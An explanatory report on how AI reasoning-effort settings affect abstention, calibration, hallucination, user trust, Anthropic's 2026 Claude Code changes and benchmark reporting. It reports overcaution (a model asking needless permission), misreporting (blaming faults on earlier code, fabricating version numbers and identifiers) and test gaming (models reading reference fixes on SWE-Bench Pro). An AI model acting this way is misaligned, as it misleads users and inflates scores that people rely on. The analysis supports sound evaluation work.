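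Many benchmarks reward guessing in the same way. Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, points out that a random guess on MMLU, a widely used test with four choices per question, earns 0.25 points on average, while declining to answer earns nothing. Ravikumar wants benchmarks to record abstentions separately from errors and to report calibration alongside accuracy.

A penalty for wrong answers changes the incentive. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one costs λ and an abstention earns 0, a model that is right with probability *p* can expect:

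expected score = *p* − λ(1 − *p*)

Answering is worthwhile only if *p*, the model's chance of being right, is greater than λ/(1 + λ), where λ is the penalty for a wrong answer. With no penalty, any chance of being right is enough. With a penalty of 1, the chance must be above 50%, and with a penalty of 4, above 80%.

Ravikumar also cites AbstentionBench, a 2025 benchmark by Kirichenko and colleagues, on which training for reasoning worsened abstention by 24% on average. That figure comes from comparing reasoning and non-reasoning models in two pairs. It reflects differences in training and doesn't measure the effect of raising one model's effort setting from low to high. The incentive to guess also can't be the whole explanation, since Grok-3 mini abstained more when it reasoned for longer.

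### How sure the model says it is

When a model does answer, a low confidence score can still alert the user that the answer may be wrong. In *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether more reasoning makes these scores more reliable. They had models rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100 on five benchmarks covering science, professional knowledge and general facts. They compared low, medium and high reasoning on o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude had no such labels, so they estimated how many tokens each o3-mini level represented and gave Claude matching budgets.

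They measured calibration by expected calibration error. To calculate it, one sorts the answers into groups by stated confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

ECE = Σ (group size ÷ number of answers) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Suppose a model gives 60 answers at 90% confidence and gets 45 right. Its accuracy on those answers is 75%, so the gap between confidence and accuracy is 15 points. If it gives another 40 answers at 60% confidence and gets 22 right, its accuracy is 55% and the gap is 5 points. The overall calibration error is the average of the two gaps, weighted by each group's share of the answers: 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 5, or 11 points.

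Mei's team found that, on average, more reasoning improved both accuracy and calibration. The benefit came where it produced more right answers. On GPQA, accuracy rose by 10.8 points from low to high reasoning effort, and calibration error fell by 5.5. On StrategyQA, where the models already did well, neither changed much. On SimpleQA, accuracy rose slightly, but calibration error rose by much more. Zhao and colleagues also saw the largest increases in wrong answers on SimpleQA, although their models could abstain, and Mei's team measured stated confidence.

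Mei and colleagues then looked only at questions that a model got wrong at every reasoning level. Accuracy on these questions is zero, so the calibration error equals the model's average stated confidence in its wrong answers. From low to high reasoning, it rose by 7 points for o3-mini and by 2 for Claude.

This subset excludes every question where extra reasoning corrected the answer, so it cannot show whether high-effort answers are less trustworthy overall. It does show that confidence can rise without the answer improving. Someone who reruns a hard question at high effort may get another wrong answer, stated more confidently, and take it as confirmation.

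Extra reasoning may be more useful when it is used to look for mistakes. The researchers gave a fresh copy of each model the first copy's reasoning and asked it to find flaws and estimate the chance that the answer was right. This improved the calibration of o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, especially on SimpleQA, but made Claude 3.7 Sonnet more overconfident.

### Declining to act, or to guess what a video hides

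Knowledge questions test whether a model can admit that it does not know a fact, but agents also need to recognise when a job does not need doing. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 200 bug reports about faults that someone had already fixed. The right response was to leave the program alone, though the agents could edit tests and documentation. The five models tested made needless changes in 35% to 65% of cases.

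The researchers tested GPT-5.4 mini at four effort levels. It correctly left the code alone in 61.5% of cases at low effort, 63.3% at medium, 64.3% at high and 65.8% at extra-high. The 4.3-point gain is smaller than the margin of error on each figure, about 7 points. In their main results, the same model with the same instructions scored only 60.5% at extra-high, below its low-effort score in this comparison.

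Gloaguen and colleagues report a *p*-value of 0.083 for the upward trend, which is above the usual significance threshold of 0.05. Their test uses only the order of the four results. Of the 24 possible orders, one rises steadily and one falls steadily, so the lowest *p*-value the test can give is 2/24, or 0.083. The result could not have been significant, however large the gain. The data are compatible with a small benefit from more effort or with none.

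Changing the instructions had a much larger effect. When the researchers told GPT-5.4 mini to reproduce the bug first and to leave the code alone if there was nothing to fix, its success rate rose to 88.5%. Telling it only to reproduce the bug lowered the rate to 47.5%. However, on 150 tasks where the code still needed work because an earlier fix was faulty, the combined instruction raised the share of cases in which the model wrongly did nothing from 77.3% to 93.6%.

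Video questions gave a similar result. *TRAPSBench* (Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni, 2026) uses 1,404 pairs of simulated physics videos. One video in each pair shows enough to answer a question, such as which side of a seesaw a ball rolls off. In the other, a wall may hide the outcome or the video may stop before it happens, so the right response is that the video doesn't show enough to tell.

GPT-5 abstained on 9% of the unanswerable videos at medium effort and 10% at high. When the researchers told it to answer "I don't know" if the evidence was insufficient, it abstained on 57% at both levels, and its accuracy on the answerable videos stayed at about 70%. The model could therefore recognise many of the unanswerable videos, but more effort alone did little to make it abstain.

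The same study compared models with thinking on and off, a bigger change than one step on an effort scale. Gemini 2.5 Flash abstained on 49% of the unanswerable videos with thinking and 34% without. For Alibaba's Qwen3-VL, the thinking version abstained on 29% and the ordinary version on 38%, but the two versions had different training, so thinking may not be the only cause of that gap. Pramono and colleagues also examined a sample of about 100 unjustified answers from each of six models. In about a quarter of those from the thinking version of Qwen, the written reasoning included doubts that the final answer left out, so a user who saw only the answer would not know about them.

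### Hallucination rates of current models

The most recent figures for the leading models come from Artificial Analysis, which tests AI models independently. Its benchmark consists of factual questions in areas such as law, health, business and software. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and abstentions. The rows below for Google, Anthropic and GPT-6 Astra come from its article *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026), and the GPT-6.2 rows come from its article *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026).

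| Model | Effort level tested | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | high | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | high | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | max | 50% |
| GPT-6 Astra | max | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | max | 55% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | max | 59% |

The models with the lowest hallucination rates ran at high effort and the others at max, but the table does not show that max effort causes hallucinations, because it compares models from different developers. High is also the top setting on Gemini 4 Argon. Isolating the effect of effort would require running the same model on the same questions at several effort levels.

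A low hallucination rate also doesn't mean that a model knows more. Gemini 4 Argon, with a hallucination rate of 4%, answered 48% of the questions correctly, got about 2% wrong and gave no full answer to the other 50%. Claude Opus 5.5's hallucination rate and net score (the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones) imply that it got about 65% right and 17% wrong. The two models' net scores are close, at 48 for Opus and 46 for Argon. Someone who can easily check an answer might prefer Opus, while someone who can't would have reason to prefer Argon.

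A few of Artificial Analysis's results do compare one model at two levels, but they come from an older version of the test and can't be compared with the table. Claude Opus 5 had an accuracy of 60% and a net score of 35 at extra-high, and 61% and 37 at max. These figures imply that it answered about 25 questions in 100 wrongly at extra-high and about 24 at max, a hallucination rate of about 62% at both levels. GPT-6 Astra's net score was 44 at high and 43 at extra-high. Neither model's tendency to guess seems to have changed much, but each comparison covers only one step near the top of the scale, so the results don't show how low and max differ.

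The rate can vary much more between models. On the older test, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a rate of 92% for GPT-6 Astra's predecessor and 51% for GPT-6 Astra at max effort. Heavy reasoning therefore does not inevitably make a model prone to guessing.

### What makes people trust an answer

When a model abstains, the user knows to look elsewhere, but a wrong answer does harm if the user believes it. Over-reliance means accepting an AI output more readily than its accuracy justifies. Higher effort could encourage over-reliance if people treat signs of work, such as a longer explanation or a longer wait, as signs of accuracy.

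In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) showed participants questions with a language model's answers and explanations, then asked them to estimate the probability that each answer was correct. With the models' ordinary explanations, people overestimated how often the answers were right. Lengthening the explanations made participants more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers reworded the explanations to express uncertainty that matched the model's internal confidence, participants estimated more accurately whether the answers were correct.

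In an experiment with 308 people who answered questions with a model's help, explanations made participants rely more on the model's answers, both correct and incorrect (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*). Participants relied less on incorrect answers when the response included sources or when the explanation contradicted itself.

These results apply most directly to products that show the model's reasoning or a summary of it. They may matter less where the reasoning is hidden, because a higher setting does not always make the visible reply longer, as is the case with Claude Fable 5.2. When the reasoning is hidden, users may notice only the setting's name, the wait and the price.

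The effect of a wait depends on what people think the system is doing. *The Labor Illusion* (Buell and Norton, 2011) describes five experiments with simulated travel and dating websites. When a site showed its work while people waited, they could prefer it to a site that returned identical results at once. A chatbot that displays its searches and reasoning steps while the user waits gives a similar impression of work.

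*Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions* (Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans, 2020) reports seven studies with 1,928 participants. People judged slow predictions from an algorithm to be less accurate than fast ones and were less willing to rely on them, but they judged slow predictions from a human to be more accurate. Participants took slowness as a sign of effort in both cases, but they thought prediction was easy for an algorithm, so they did not see its effort as a sign of quality.

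That study predates chatbots that tell users they are "thinking". People who expect hard questions to be difficult for a reasoning model may judge its delays more like a person's. If so, a long wait would make them trust it more, but the experiments on algorithms did not test this.

A wait can also give people time to think for themselves. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos had 199 people make decisions with help from a simulated AI. Some designs pushed participants to think before accepting the AI's advice, and one made them wait before seeing it. As a group, these designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the advice with an explanation, although people liked the most effective designs least.

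None of these five studies told participants that an answer came from a low, high or max setting, so they provide only indirect evidence about effort labels. A direct test would show people identical answers under different labels and measure how often they accepted the wrong ones. It could vary the waiting time separately, to distinguish the label's effect from the effect of waiting.

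## Can a provider change what a setting delivers without users noticing?

A provider can change what a setting delivers without users noticing, as Anthropic did in early 2026 with its coding agent, Claude Code. Over ten weeks, it made five changes to how its models reasoned, remembered and replied in Claude Code. Only one changed the effort level, and some users missed it despite a notice from Anthropic. The other four left the level alone, so a user who had chosen high effort could not tell from the setting that anything had changed.

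### Five changes in ten weeks

Claude Opus 4.6 launched in Claude Code in February with a default effort level of high. From February 9, Claude Code used adaptive thinking with the model instead of a fixed thinking budget.

Some users found that the model occasionally thought for so long at high effort that Claude Code seemed to have frozen. Anthropic's account of what went wrong, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, describes internal tests in which medium effort was much faster on most tasks and only slightly worse. On March 4, the company lowered the default effort level to medium. Over the following week, it hid the model's reasoning from the Claude Code screen, though users could bring back summaries through a settings file.

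Complaints about Claude Code's work grew during March. In early April, Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD, posted an analysis of 6,852 sessions on GitHub. She concluded that Claude "cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*).

Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, answered on April 6 and copied his reply to Hacker News. He said that hiding the reasoning had changed only the display. He named adaptive thinking and the medium default as the two changes that could have shortened the reasoning itself, and said that Anthropic had evaluated both carefully. On April 7, Anthropic changed the default back to high.

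That reversal may not have reached everyone at once. AI Tool Briefing's *Claude's Hidden Performance Cut* quotes an April 7 changelog entry that restored high effort for Team and Enterprise customers and for people using API keys or cloud providers, but did not mention the individual Pro and Max plans. By April 23, when Anthropic published its account, the default for all users was extra-high on the new Claude Opus 4.7 and high on other models.

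The account also disclosed two faults unrelated to the default. One came from a change Anthropic made on March 26 to try to make old sessions cheaper to resume. If a session had been idle for more than an hour, Claude Code was supposed to delete the model's older reasoning once. Because of a bug, it did so again on every later turn and kept only the most recent block. If the user sent a message while the model was using a tool, even the reasoning from the current turn was lost. The model kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users saw it repeat itself and choose odd tools.

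The bug passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of tests. Two unrelated experiments, one of them a change to how Claude Code displayed reasoning, made it harder to reproduce. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause. It believes the bug also used up subscribers' allowances faster, because its servers had to reprocess conversations instead of reusing a stored copy.

The other fault was an instruction that Anthropic added to the system prompt on April 16. It limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and, for most tasks, 100 words in the final reply. Anthropic had seen no harm in several weeks of internal testing. Broader tests then showed a 3% drop on one evaluation for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the instruction on April 20.

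| Change | Dates | Effect on the effort level |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive thinking on Opus 4.6 | from February 9 | none |
| Lower default | March 4 to April 7 | medium instead of high, unless the user had chosen a level |
| Reasoning hidden from the screen | in stages from early March | none |
| Bug that deleted earlier reasoning | March 26 to April 10 | none |
| Limits on the length of replies | April 16 to April 20 | none |

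Businesses that sent requests directly to Anthropic's API were not affected by the last four changes. "High" still meant the same thing in the API after March 4, but Claude Code no longer used it by default.

### What the session logs can show

benvanik (2026), in *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, posted the same figures as Laurenzo and noted that Claude had produced the analysis from benvanik's own logs. The figures therefore describe one very heavy user's work, on four systems-programming projects, between January 30 and April 1.

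The analysis covers 17,871 blocks of reasoning and 234,760 tool calls. One of its main measures is how many files the model read for each edit. A model that reads more before editing is more likely to find what else its change will affect.

| Week starting | Files read per edit | Changes that week |
|---|---|---|
| January 26 | 21.8 | |
| February 2 | 6.3 | |
| February 9 | 5.2 | adaptive thinking |
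| February 16 | 2.8 | |
| February 23 | 3.2 | |
| March 2 | 2.5 | lower default; Anthropic starts hiding reasoning |
| March 9 | 2.2 | |
| March 16 | 1.7 | |
| March 23 | 2.0 | deletion bug |
| March 30 | 1.6 | |

Most of the fall in reasoning length came before Anthropic lowered the default effort level. The median reasoning block was about 2,200 characters long up to February 8, about 720 in late February and about 600 after March 12, so about 1,480 of the 1,600-character drop had happened by the end of February.

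The later lengths are estimates based on signature length, because Anthropic had hidden the reasoning by then. Each block carries a signature, a string of code that stays in the log. Where both were available, the length of the signature correlated closely with the length of the reasoning (0.971). The estimates assume that this correlation held after the reasoning was hidden.

Cherny objected that an analysis of stored transcripts could mistake hidden reasoning for missing reasoning. But all the reasoning in these logs was visible until March 4, so hidden reasoning cannot explain the February drop. The change in the default cannot explain it either, because Cherny dated that change to March 3, even though he listed it among the February changes. Of the changes he named, only adaptive thinking came early enough to have caused the drop.

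Even so, the logs aren't proof that adaptive thinking caused the shorter reasoning. It was introduced with a new model, Opus 4.6, which might have reasoned more briefly than its predecessor under the old arrangement too. A shorter median block also doesn't necessarily mean less reasoning in total, because a model might reason more often.

The user's work also changed, and different work can call for different amounts of reading. In February, benvanik ran one to three sessions at a time, and in early March five to ten or more, across ten projects. Requests to the model rose from 1,498 in February to 119,341 in March. The ratio had already fallen from 21.8 to 6.3 before any of the five changes, although the 21.8 figure covers only a few days.

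The lower default could have contributed to the further decline in March. Edits to files the model had not recently read rose from 24.2% of all edits between February 13 and March 7 to 33.7% between March 8 and March 23. But the default changed within days of the reasoning being hidden and the number of sessions growing. The analysis compares periods instead of effort levels, so it cannot show how much each change contributed to the increase.

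The deletion bug overlaps with only the last week of the data. During that period, the user interrupted the model 11.4 times per 1,000 tool calls, up from 5.9 earlier in March. The increase would be consistent with the model repeatedly forgetting its reasons, but the bug affected only sessions that had been idle for over an hour, and the analysis does not separate those out. The limits on reply length were introduced two weeks after the data ended, so they could not have affected the results.

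In the analysis, a script flagged the model 173 times in the 17 days after March 8, and never earlier, for stopping early, asking needless permission or blaming faults on earlier code. But benvanik wrote the script in response to those behaviours, adding each phrase it searched for after a specific incident, so the lack of earlier flags is poor evidence that the behaviours never happened before March 8.

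The analysis also suggests that Anthropic was rationing reasoning when its servers were busy, but this evidence depends on two hours of the day with little data. Before the company hid the reasoning, the median signature was 2.6 times as long in the highest hour of the day as in the lowest. Afterwards, it was 8.8 times as long. The highest hour, 1 a.m., had only 13 blocks of reasoning, and the second highest had 50. Without those two hours, the ratio is again about 2.6.

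Other evidence of a decline is also hard to tie to the effort setting. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, reports that Dave Kennedy, the head of the security company TrustedSec, told Forbes his team had measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code. The same article cites tests by Veracode, another security company, in which Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of coding tasks and Opus 4.1, a much older model, did so in 51%. Those tests compare different models, so they don't show what happened to one model between February and April. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* mentions another possibility, that people had grown used to the model and noticed its flaws more.

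### High effort with no reasoning

Choosing a higher level helped some users, but others had problems even at high settings, which suggests that the lower default was not the only cause. One user told Cherny that they had lost about a day's work to the drop in quality but had seen no terrible sessions since switching to max. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a research manager at Microsoft, wrote that Claude Code was "extremely sloppy" even at max, as Nolan reported.

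In a second Hacker News comment, Cherny said he had looked into some of these cases by reading five transcripts that a user had submitted. Anthropic's records confirmed that every request in those sessions had been set to high effort. Yet the model had produced no reasoning on the turns where it made something up, while the turns where it reasoned at length were correct.

The model had invented a version number for the payment company Stripe's API, the end of an identifier for a saved version of some code, and a list of software packages. A model can't deduce any of these by reasoning more, but if it reasons first, it may detect that it lacks the information and look it up. An agent with tools could have checked all three.

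Cherny's explanation was that adaptive thinking had given too little reasoning to certain turns. The software had correctly sent "high" with each request, but the model had then done no reasoning on some turns. The setting governed how much the model tended to reason over a session but did not guarantee reasoning on any particular turn, including turns where the user most needed a careful answer.

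Five transcripts can't show how common this was, especially since the user chose them because something had gone wrong. They also don't prove that the lack of reasoning caused the errors. As a temporary remedy, Cherny offered a setting that turned off adaptive thinking and gave the model a fixed budget. One user said it made a huge difference. Another got similarly poor results with it in several more sessions and concluded that adaptive thinking was not the cause.

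Cherny said his team was investigating with the people responsible for the model. In its April 23 account, Anthropic attributed the complaints to the lower default, the deletion bug and the limits on reply length, and did not mention adaptive thinking. All three began in March or April, so they don't explain the February decline in benvanik's logs. Cherny's remedy would not work on Claude Fable 5.2, where adaptive thinking is always on.

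With the reasoning hidden, a user in this position would have seen the word "high" and a plausible answer. If the reasoning had been visible, the user could at least have seen which turns had none. Several people who replied to Cherny said they used to read the reasoning for similar purposes, such as stopping the model when it was heading the wrong way. Others pointed out that written reasoning does not always match how a model reached its answer. That is a fair objection to trusting the content of the reasoning, but it matters less to someone who only wants to know whether there was any.

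### Did Anthropic tell its users?

Anthropic and its critics disagree about whether it gave fair notice of the lower default. Cherny said that Anthropic had notified users of the change in a dialog where they could opt out, and that Claude Code had displayed the effort level the first few times they opened it afterwards. He also posted about the change publicly. When Axios asked about the complaints, Anthropic pointed to a March 6 message in which he told users that they could change the level at any time and that their choice would persist.

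Reporters as well as customers criticized the changes. Nolan wrote that Anthropic had "quietly made" them, and reported that many users felt the company had not highlighted them. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the changelog had listed the new default. AI Tool Briefing went further than Nolan and claimed that nobody had told users, either through a changelog entry at the time or by email.

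That last claim is too strong, given the dialog and the message of March 6. But notices don't always reach users. The user who lost a day's work learned about the medium default only after the quality of the output "nosedived". Pro subscribers who did know about the default still could not change the effort level in the desktop app or in Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work.

After the first complaints, Anthropic added startup notices and a selector showing the current effort level. It also brought back "ultrathink", a keyword that raises the effort for a single turn, but most users still kept the medium setting.

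People can keep a default because it suits them or because they never think about it, and Anthropic's figures do not distinguish between the two reasons. If most users had only simple tasks, medium may have served them well and saved them time. If users assumed Anthropic had picked the best setting for their work, the notices gave them little reason to doubt it. Anthropic reversed the change because customers said they would rather start with the more capable setting and lower it for simple tasks. The people who complained probably had the hardest work, so their preference may not have been typical.

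Critics also suspected that Anthropic had lowered the default to save money or computing power. The company had recently suffered outages and tightened its usage limits at peak hours, and it told Nolan that demand had stretched its infrastructure. But it told Axios that the change had nothing to do with limits on computing power, or with Mythos, the larger model it was testing. It said it had lowered the default because of long waits and heavy token use.

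Both explanations could be true, because a lower default saves both the user's allowance and the provider's computing power. A provider that charges by the token earns more when the model reasons more, but under a flat subscription it saves money when the model reasons less. By the estimate in benvanik's post, the work done in March would have cost $42,121 at API prices, while the subscriptions cost $400. A provider loses money on a customer like that. That incentive is a reason to want clear notice of such changes, whatever the motive was in this case. Maier (2026), in *Turning AI Into Light Bulbs*, likens a vendor's power over defaults to planned obsolescence.

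Anthropic's account did not end the argument, and Nolan reported that one user complained on X that the company had "gaslit" its customers and pretended nothing was wrong. The software developer Willison (2026) took the account as confirmation that the complaints were about real problems, and noted that the faults were in the software around the models, not in the models themselves. Users would find it hard to tell which kind of fault they were seeing, since both produce worse work at the same setting.

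### What Anthropic promised, and what followed

Anthropic reset the usage limits of all subscribers on April 23 and promised several changes to how it worked. It said it would:

- have more of its staff use the same public version of Claude Code as its customers
- improve its automated code reviewer, which had found the deletion bug in a later trial with Opus 4.7 and the full code, and release the improved version to customers
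- test every change to the system prompt on each model, and measure the effect of individual lines
- introduce any change that might make the model less capable gradually, after a trial period and a wider set of tests
- explain product decisions through a new account on X and in threads on GitHub

Most items on the list concern work inside the company, which outsiders cannot observe. Anthropic also did not promise to warn users before lowering a default, and it did not offer to show how much reasoning each answer had received, which benvanik had requested in the post. Both steps would have helped in March.

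Users have gained more control since then. Anthropic's *Best practices for using Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code* openly states the new default of extra-high and recommends it for most coding work by agents. Hallie's guide to choosing a level followed in July. By August, people could also choose the effort level in Cowork and in ordinary chats, according to Anthropic's *What does Claude's effort setting control*. That guide suggests raising the level if the model misses instructions or stops before the work is finished, and lowering it if the replies get longer but no better.

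Faults like the deletion bug kept appearing. Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.267 Major Updates* (2026) counted 39 bug fixes in a release that September, eight of them for cases where Claude Code had wrongly discarded reasoning or the stored copy of a conversation. So five months after the April account, some sessions could still lose reasoning while their effort level stayed the same. The number alone does not show whether Anthropic had become worse at avoiding such bugs or better at finding them.

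The September release also lets businesses control spending by capping the effort level, either overall or for a particular model. A cap set by the business may now limit the level an employee can choose.

### New labels and new models

A provider can also change what a label means by adding a higher one. In *I'm Paying $200/Month for Claude. Anthropic Quietly Downgraded What I'm Getting*, Tanner describes keeping a team of coding agents on high because it was the top setting in Claude Code. In late March 2026, Tanner found a new level above it, called max, and had seen no email or banner announcing it.

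The high setting's position on the scale had changed. Someone who had chosen it to get the most the product could offer was no longer getting that, though the screen still showed the same word. Tanner's complaint does not establish that the agents did less work at high than before. The arrival of extra-high in April had a similar effect, because a user who had saved high when it was the default could end up one step below the default on Opus 4.7.

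OpenAI and Google have also lowered their defaults, but they did so when releasing new models, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Developers got the lower default only if they switched, and they could test the new model first. In Claude Code, the default changed for people who were already using Opus 4.6, without any action on their part. A router, such as the one OpenAI introduced with GPT-5, can also change what existing users get, even if no default changes, because the company can adjust which questions it sends to a reasoning model.

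Choosing a level explicitly protects users when a provider changes the default. It would not have protected them from the deletion bug or from turns where the model skipped reasoning.

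## Can published scores mislead about the setting people use?

Published scores can overstate the performance people get, because developers often report a model's best result across all effort levels, while people who don't choose a level may get a lower one by default. The difference may be only a few points, but it can change which model ranks first. High effort can also inflate a score by making a model more likely to look up the test's answers.

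### What a score depends on

A benchmark score describes a model at a specific effort level, with a specific set of tools and number of attempts. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* gives five results for that model on the company's Intelligence Index, which combines tests of knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge.

| Effort level | Index score | Minutes per task | Output tokens for the whole index |
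|---|---|---|---|
| low | 43 | 3.1 | 10.3 million |
| medium | 52 | 6.6 | 18.2 million |
| high | 55 | 8.0 | 25.6 million |
| extra-high | 55 | 9.4 | 32.3 million |
| max | 57 | 19.2 | 54.3 million |

At max effort, the model scores well above the median of 44 for models in its price range, but at low effort it scores just below that median.

Scores also depend on how many attempts the model gets. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, includes results on SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what a program does without seeing its source code. GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks in a single attempt and 99.2% within four. The lower figure is the relevant one for someone who plans to run each task once.

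A model's score can include another model's work. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a *System Card* (2026), a report on the model's tests, capabilities and risks, which lists a score of 84.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.1. In 20.9% of those trials, Fable 5's safeguards refused the task and the older Claude Opus 4.8 took over. Claude's apps make the same switch, but the API doesn't by default, so a developer could get a refusal on a task that counted towards the score.

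*Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5's overall score barely changed, from 75.14% to 74.92%, when the testing company Vals AI counted the model's refusals as failures. But its scores fell sharply in the subjects its safeguards cover.

### Headline levels and defaults

For the results in that system card, Anthropic's standard setup was max effort, averaged over five trials, with exceptions such as high effort for Terminal-Bench. In its launch post, OpenAI gives one rule for all its tables: "Evaluation scores are the maximum at any effort."

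The table below compares the effort levels used for some recent results with the API defaults. The FrontierCode score comes from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, and Artificial Analysis measured the others. OpenAI's developer guides don't give a default for GPT-6 Astra, so that default comes from Artificial Analysis.

| Model | Published result | Level tested | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 57 on the Intelligence Index | max | medium |
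| Claude Fable 5.2 | 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0 | extra-high | high |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% hallucination rate | max | medium |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% hallucination rate | high | medium |

All four models ran between one and three levels above their defaults. For GPT-6 Astra, the score differed by five points on the index, and each task took about three times as long at max as at medium. A default is only a rough guide to what people use, but most Claude Code users kept medium when Anthropic made it the default.

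A model's best score sometimes comes from a setting below the maximum. LLM Reference, a site that collects benchmark results, lists Claude Fable 5.1's best score on one version of FrontierCode as 50.9%, at medium effort. OpenAI's launch post gives the same score without the effort level. Anthropic corrected its own card two days after publishing it, because Fable 5 had done best on one business simulation at high effort, not at max as the card had stated.

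Reporting the best of several levels also makes a model look slightly better than it is. Suppose a model has five levels, each with a true score of 50%, and random error shifts each measured score by about 2 points. The highest of the five scores will average about 52.3%. With three levels it will average about 51.7%, so reporting the best score slightly favors models with more levels.

Reporting scores at maximum effort is useful for showing what a model can do at its best. It is also safer when testing for dangerous abilities, which a low-effort test could understate. But someone choosing a model for everyday work needs scores at the effort level they will use.

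### How the level can change a ranking

Claude Fable 5 ranks above or below an older model on FrontierCode depending on the reasoning-effort level. The coding company Cognition built FrontierCode from 150 programming tasks, and the 50 hardest form a subset called Diamond. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) defines two measures. The pass rate is the share of solutions that meet every requirement a project's maintainer would insist on. The score also reflects qualities such as style and readability, and is zero for any solution that fails one of those requirements.

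At extra-high effort, Fable 5 had a Diamond score of 29.3% and a pass rate of 30.2%. The text of Anthropic's card gives no figures for other levels, but a chart shows the pass rate at each one. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026) estimates from the chart that the pass rate rises from roughly 11.5% at low effort to 30.9% at max, the same figures Martin gave.

The 30.9% at max is a pass rate, so the comparable figure for extra-high is 30.2%, not the headline score of 29.3%. Going from extra-high to max added only 0.7 points, or about two more passes in 250 runs (five for each task).

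| Model | Effort level | Pass rate on FrontierCode Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | extra-high | 6.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | low | 11.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | extra-high | 14.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | extra-high | 30.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | max | 30.9% |

With both at extra-high effort, Fable 5 passed about twice as often as Opus 4.8. At low effort, Fable 5's pass rate was three percentage points below Opus 4.8's at extra-high. That gap equals one and a half tasks out of 50, so it is weak evidence that Opus 4.8 is better in that comparison. But someone who chose Fable 5 for its headline score and ran it at low would have no good reason to expect it to beat the older model at extra-high.

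Anthropic states that Fable 5 at medium effort or above beat every other model at any effort level. In a test by Cursor, which makes a coding tool, Fable 5 similarly led at every level from medium upwards. Neither result covers Fable 5 at low effort.

The rule for choosing which effort level to report can also change a rival's score. Lu and colleagues ran each model at every level and reported its best result, which gave GPT-5.5 a Diamond score of 6.3%. Anthropic's card compares all models at extra-high, where GPT-5.5 scores 5.7%. The difference is too small to affect the ranking here, but it could change the order of two closely matched models.

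On easier tests, the effort level may hardly affect the score. Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model as Fable 5 but with fewer safeguards, scored 99.8% on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad at medium, high and extra-high effort, and 98.3% at low. It used about 42,000 tokens per attempt at low and 100,000 at extra-high.

A model's score can differ between tests even at the same effort level. GPT-5.5 scored 81% on Terminal-Bench when the benchmark's maintainer ran it at extra-high effort, and 83% when Anthropic ran it with the same agent software and effort level. That two-point difference is larger than Fable 5's lead over the 83% result.

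### Looking up the answer

High effort can raise a score without making a model better at solving the problem. Sun and colleagues found this on SWE-Bench Pro, whose original test environment includes each software project's history. That history can contain the fix that the project's programmers eventually wrote.

GPT-5.6 Sol read the reference fix on 7 of the 44 tasks (15.9%) at low effort and 33 (75.0%) at extra-high. Comparing the two levels would therefore partly measure how often the model looked up the answer.

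The researchers then removed the project history and limited internet access to approved sources of software packages. With these changes, GPT-5.6 Sol's solve rate at extra-high effort fell from 77.3% (34 tasks) to 59.1% (26 tasks). The model still tried to find answers online on 68.2% of tasks at extra-high and 9.1% at low, but the restrictions blocked these attempts.

All eight models in the study solved fewer tasks in the corrected environment at their highest effort level. If each model's score had been equally likely to rise or fall, all eight would have moved in the same direction less than 1% of the time. The fall was also statistically significant for five of the models individually.

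The 18-point fall may overstate how much GPT-5.6 Sol gained from reading the fixes, because the restrictions also removed older history and online documentation that a programmer could legitimately use. The model had only one run per task, and it may have read fixes without copying them.

Programmers normally look through a project's history, so the model was not necessarily breaking its instructions. But the history doesn't yet contain the fix for a new bug, so a score that depends on finding fixes there will overstate how well the model repairs new bugs.

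### Could a provider raise effort for tests?

A provider could in principle give benchmark questions more effort than its customers' requests, and Maier argues that this would be technically easy. Public benchmarks have fixed, familiar wording, so software could recognise their questions. A provider that already sets effort separately for each request could then raise it for those that look like tests. Maier also sees a commercial motive, since the leading models score within a few points of each other.

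Maier's main point is that public scores could not reveal this. A table would look the same whether a model was really that good or the provider had raised its effort for the test. In terms of probability:

odds after seeing the table = odds before × (chance of this table if effort was raised ÷ chance of this table if it was not)

If the table is equally likely in both cases, the fraction is 1 and the odds stay the same. Someone who thought there was a 5% chance of such manipulation should still think so after seeing the scores.

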